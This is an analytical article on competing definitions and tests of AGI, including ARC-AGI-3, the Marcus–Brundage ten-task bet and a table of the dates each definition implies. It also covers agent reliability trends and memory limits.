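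ARC Prize made clear when it launched the test that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that AGI has arrived. The games are small, their rules never vary at random, and each has a definite goal, which is true of few problems outside games. A specialised program may also do well on puzzles of this kind, as Deep Blue did at chess. According to Faisal, a model with 76 million parameters, about a twentieth of GPT-2's size, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard of the older ARC-AGI-2, but that model surely lacks general intelligence.

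ARC Prize is now preparing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. The foundation announced from the start that it would keep building harder tests, which is a reason not to see this one as another case of the AI effect. Chollet has also named a stopping point, saying that AGI will be here when nobody can come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. That is a fair rule, but people could tell it had been met only after trying and failing for some time to come up with such tasks.

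### Eight tasks out of ten

A week after Astra's release, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared the model with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. The society, an association of AGI researchers, found that neither Brockman nor Jensen Huang had named a definition, a test or a threshold in their statements. It also found no generally accepted test for AGI.

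Besides Turing's test, the many proposals include the Robot Student Test, in which a machine must get through university, and Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot must enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe tried to make something like Legg and Hutter's formula practical by generating environments automatically. For Turing's test and the Lovelace test, which requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain, AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. Nobody had tested Astra directly on several other proposed abilities either.

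AGI Society also warns against adding up the achievements of different systems. A stronger internal model found OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it, so the proof is evidence of what OpenAI can build rather than of Astra's abilities.

The comparison also includes ten tasks from a bet that Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage made at the end of 2024. They agreed that success at eight of the ten by the end of 2027 would be strong evidence of general ability. The tasks are:

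- follow the plot of a new film
- do the same for a new novel
- write short biographies without inventing anything
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- turn any published proof into a form that a computer can check
- write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
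- write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar
- make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize

At the beginning of September 2026, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the tasks. *On Progress Toward AGI*, a discussion on Physics Forums, reproduces his post. Nobody seems to have published a later count, but zero now looks too strict. ARC-AGI-3 is close to the video game task, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's training data ended. AI has also turned several very long proofs into checkable form, and some people would consider the Navier–Stokes proof equal to a Nobel discovery. A generous judge might count three tasks as done, which is still five too few.

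Marcus made his bet on the ten tasks about ten months before the definition he helped Hendrycks and colleagues write came out, so Forrester has the order backwards when it accuses him of moving the goalposts from the definition to the tasks. Its objection that several tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI is stronger. An ordinary adult could manage the film, the novel, the biographies and the video game, but would fail most of the rest. Eight out of ten is too strict a test of whether AI has reached human level, since almost no human would pass.

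### Memory, reliability and physical work

Two of the systems' remaining weaknesses would matter under almost any definition. The first is their limited ability to learn on the job. An employee can learn from a mistake and avoid it months later, but a language model's parameters don't change while it works, so it can only reread notes or an earlier conversation. Huxiu points out that Astra discards the shorthand it invented for a game once the game ends, and has to start again in the next one.

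Hendrycks and colleagues regard long contexts and searchable notes as workarounds that hide this defect, and doubt that these can handle weeks of accumulated experience. Other people may not care how a system remembers, as long as it does. This is the same dispute as the one over the ARC-AGI-3 harness. Someone who judges the model alone will date AGI later than someone who judges the whole system.

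Reliability also moves the date, and here it is possible to estimate by how much. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how often its agents finish research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. If the odds of success on the shorter tasks kept growing at the same pace, agents would reach

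- 50% in November 2026
- 90% in early 2028
- 99% in the middle of 2029.

Two measurements are far too few for a forecast, but two people who agree about the trend could still place AGI more than two years apart because one would accept a worker who fails half the time and the other would not. Success rates also varied widely around the average. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

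High test scores don't guarantee good judgment either. Huxiu describes an AI that ran a San Francisco shop by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave without thinking, and lost $62,000 in its first four months. GPT-6.2 Astra has the perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, but thezvi, in *AI #197*, found it more intelligent and in many ways less useful than before, and kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most work.

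Whether AGI must be able to do physical work is mainly a question of definition. Morris and colleagues leave physical work out, and so do Hendrycks and colleagues, who want to measure the mind rather than the quality of motors and sensors. The coffee test requires it. The charter doesn't mention it, although much economically valuable work involves lifting, cooking, building or caring for people. None of the Astra results that AGI Society lists involves a robot. If AGI has to include such work, it will arrive only when robots are good enough, however capable the software is.

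### The dates each definition gives

The answers in the table differ widely. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig think the first large language models were already general, which implies an even earlier date.

| Definition or test | Does it allow a sharp date? | Date or status it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter: success in all computable environments | No. The score can't be computed and has no mark for human level | None |
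| Chollet: learning any skill as efficiently as people | Only afterwards, when nobody can find tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI | Not yet. ARC-AGI-3 has fallen, and ARC-AGI-4 is due in early 2027 |
| OpenAI's charter: most economically valuable work | Only with a fixed list of work and an agreed meaning of "most" | Unsettled. OpenAI's executives ranged from "now" to "80% of the way" |
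| *Levels of AGI*: breadth and performance | Several dates, one for each level, once someone chooses the tests | "Emerging" by 2023, and not yet "competent" in the 2025 update |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: ten cognitive abilities | Yes, when a system scores 100% | 57% in 2025. Early 2029 on a straight line, but later or never if memory doesn't improve |
| Marcus and Brundage: eight tasks out of ten | Yes, when a system passes the eighth task | None passed by early September 2026, according to Marcus. The bet ends in December 2027 |
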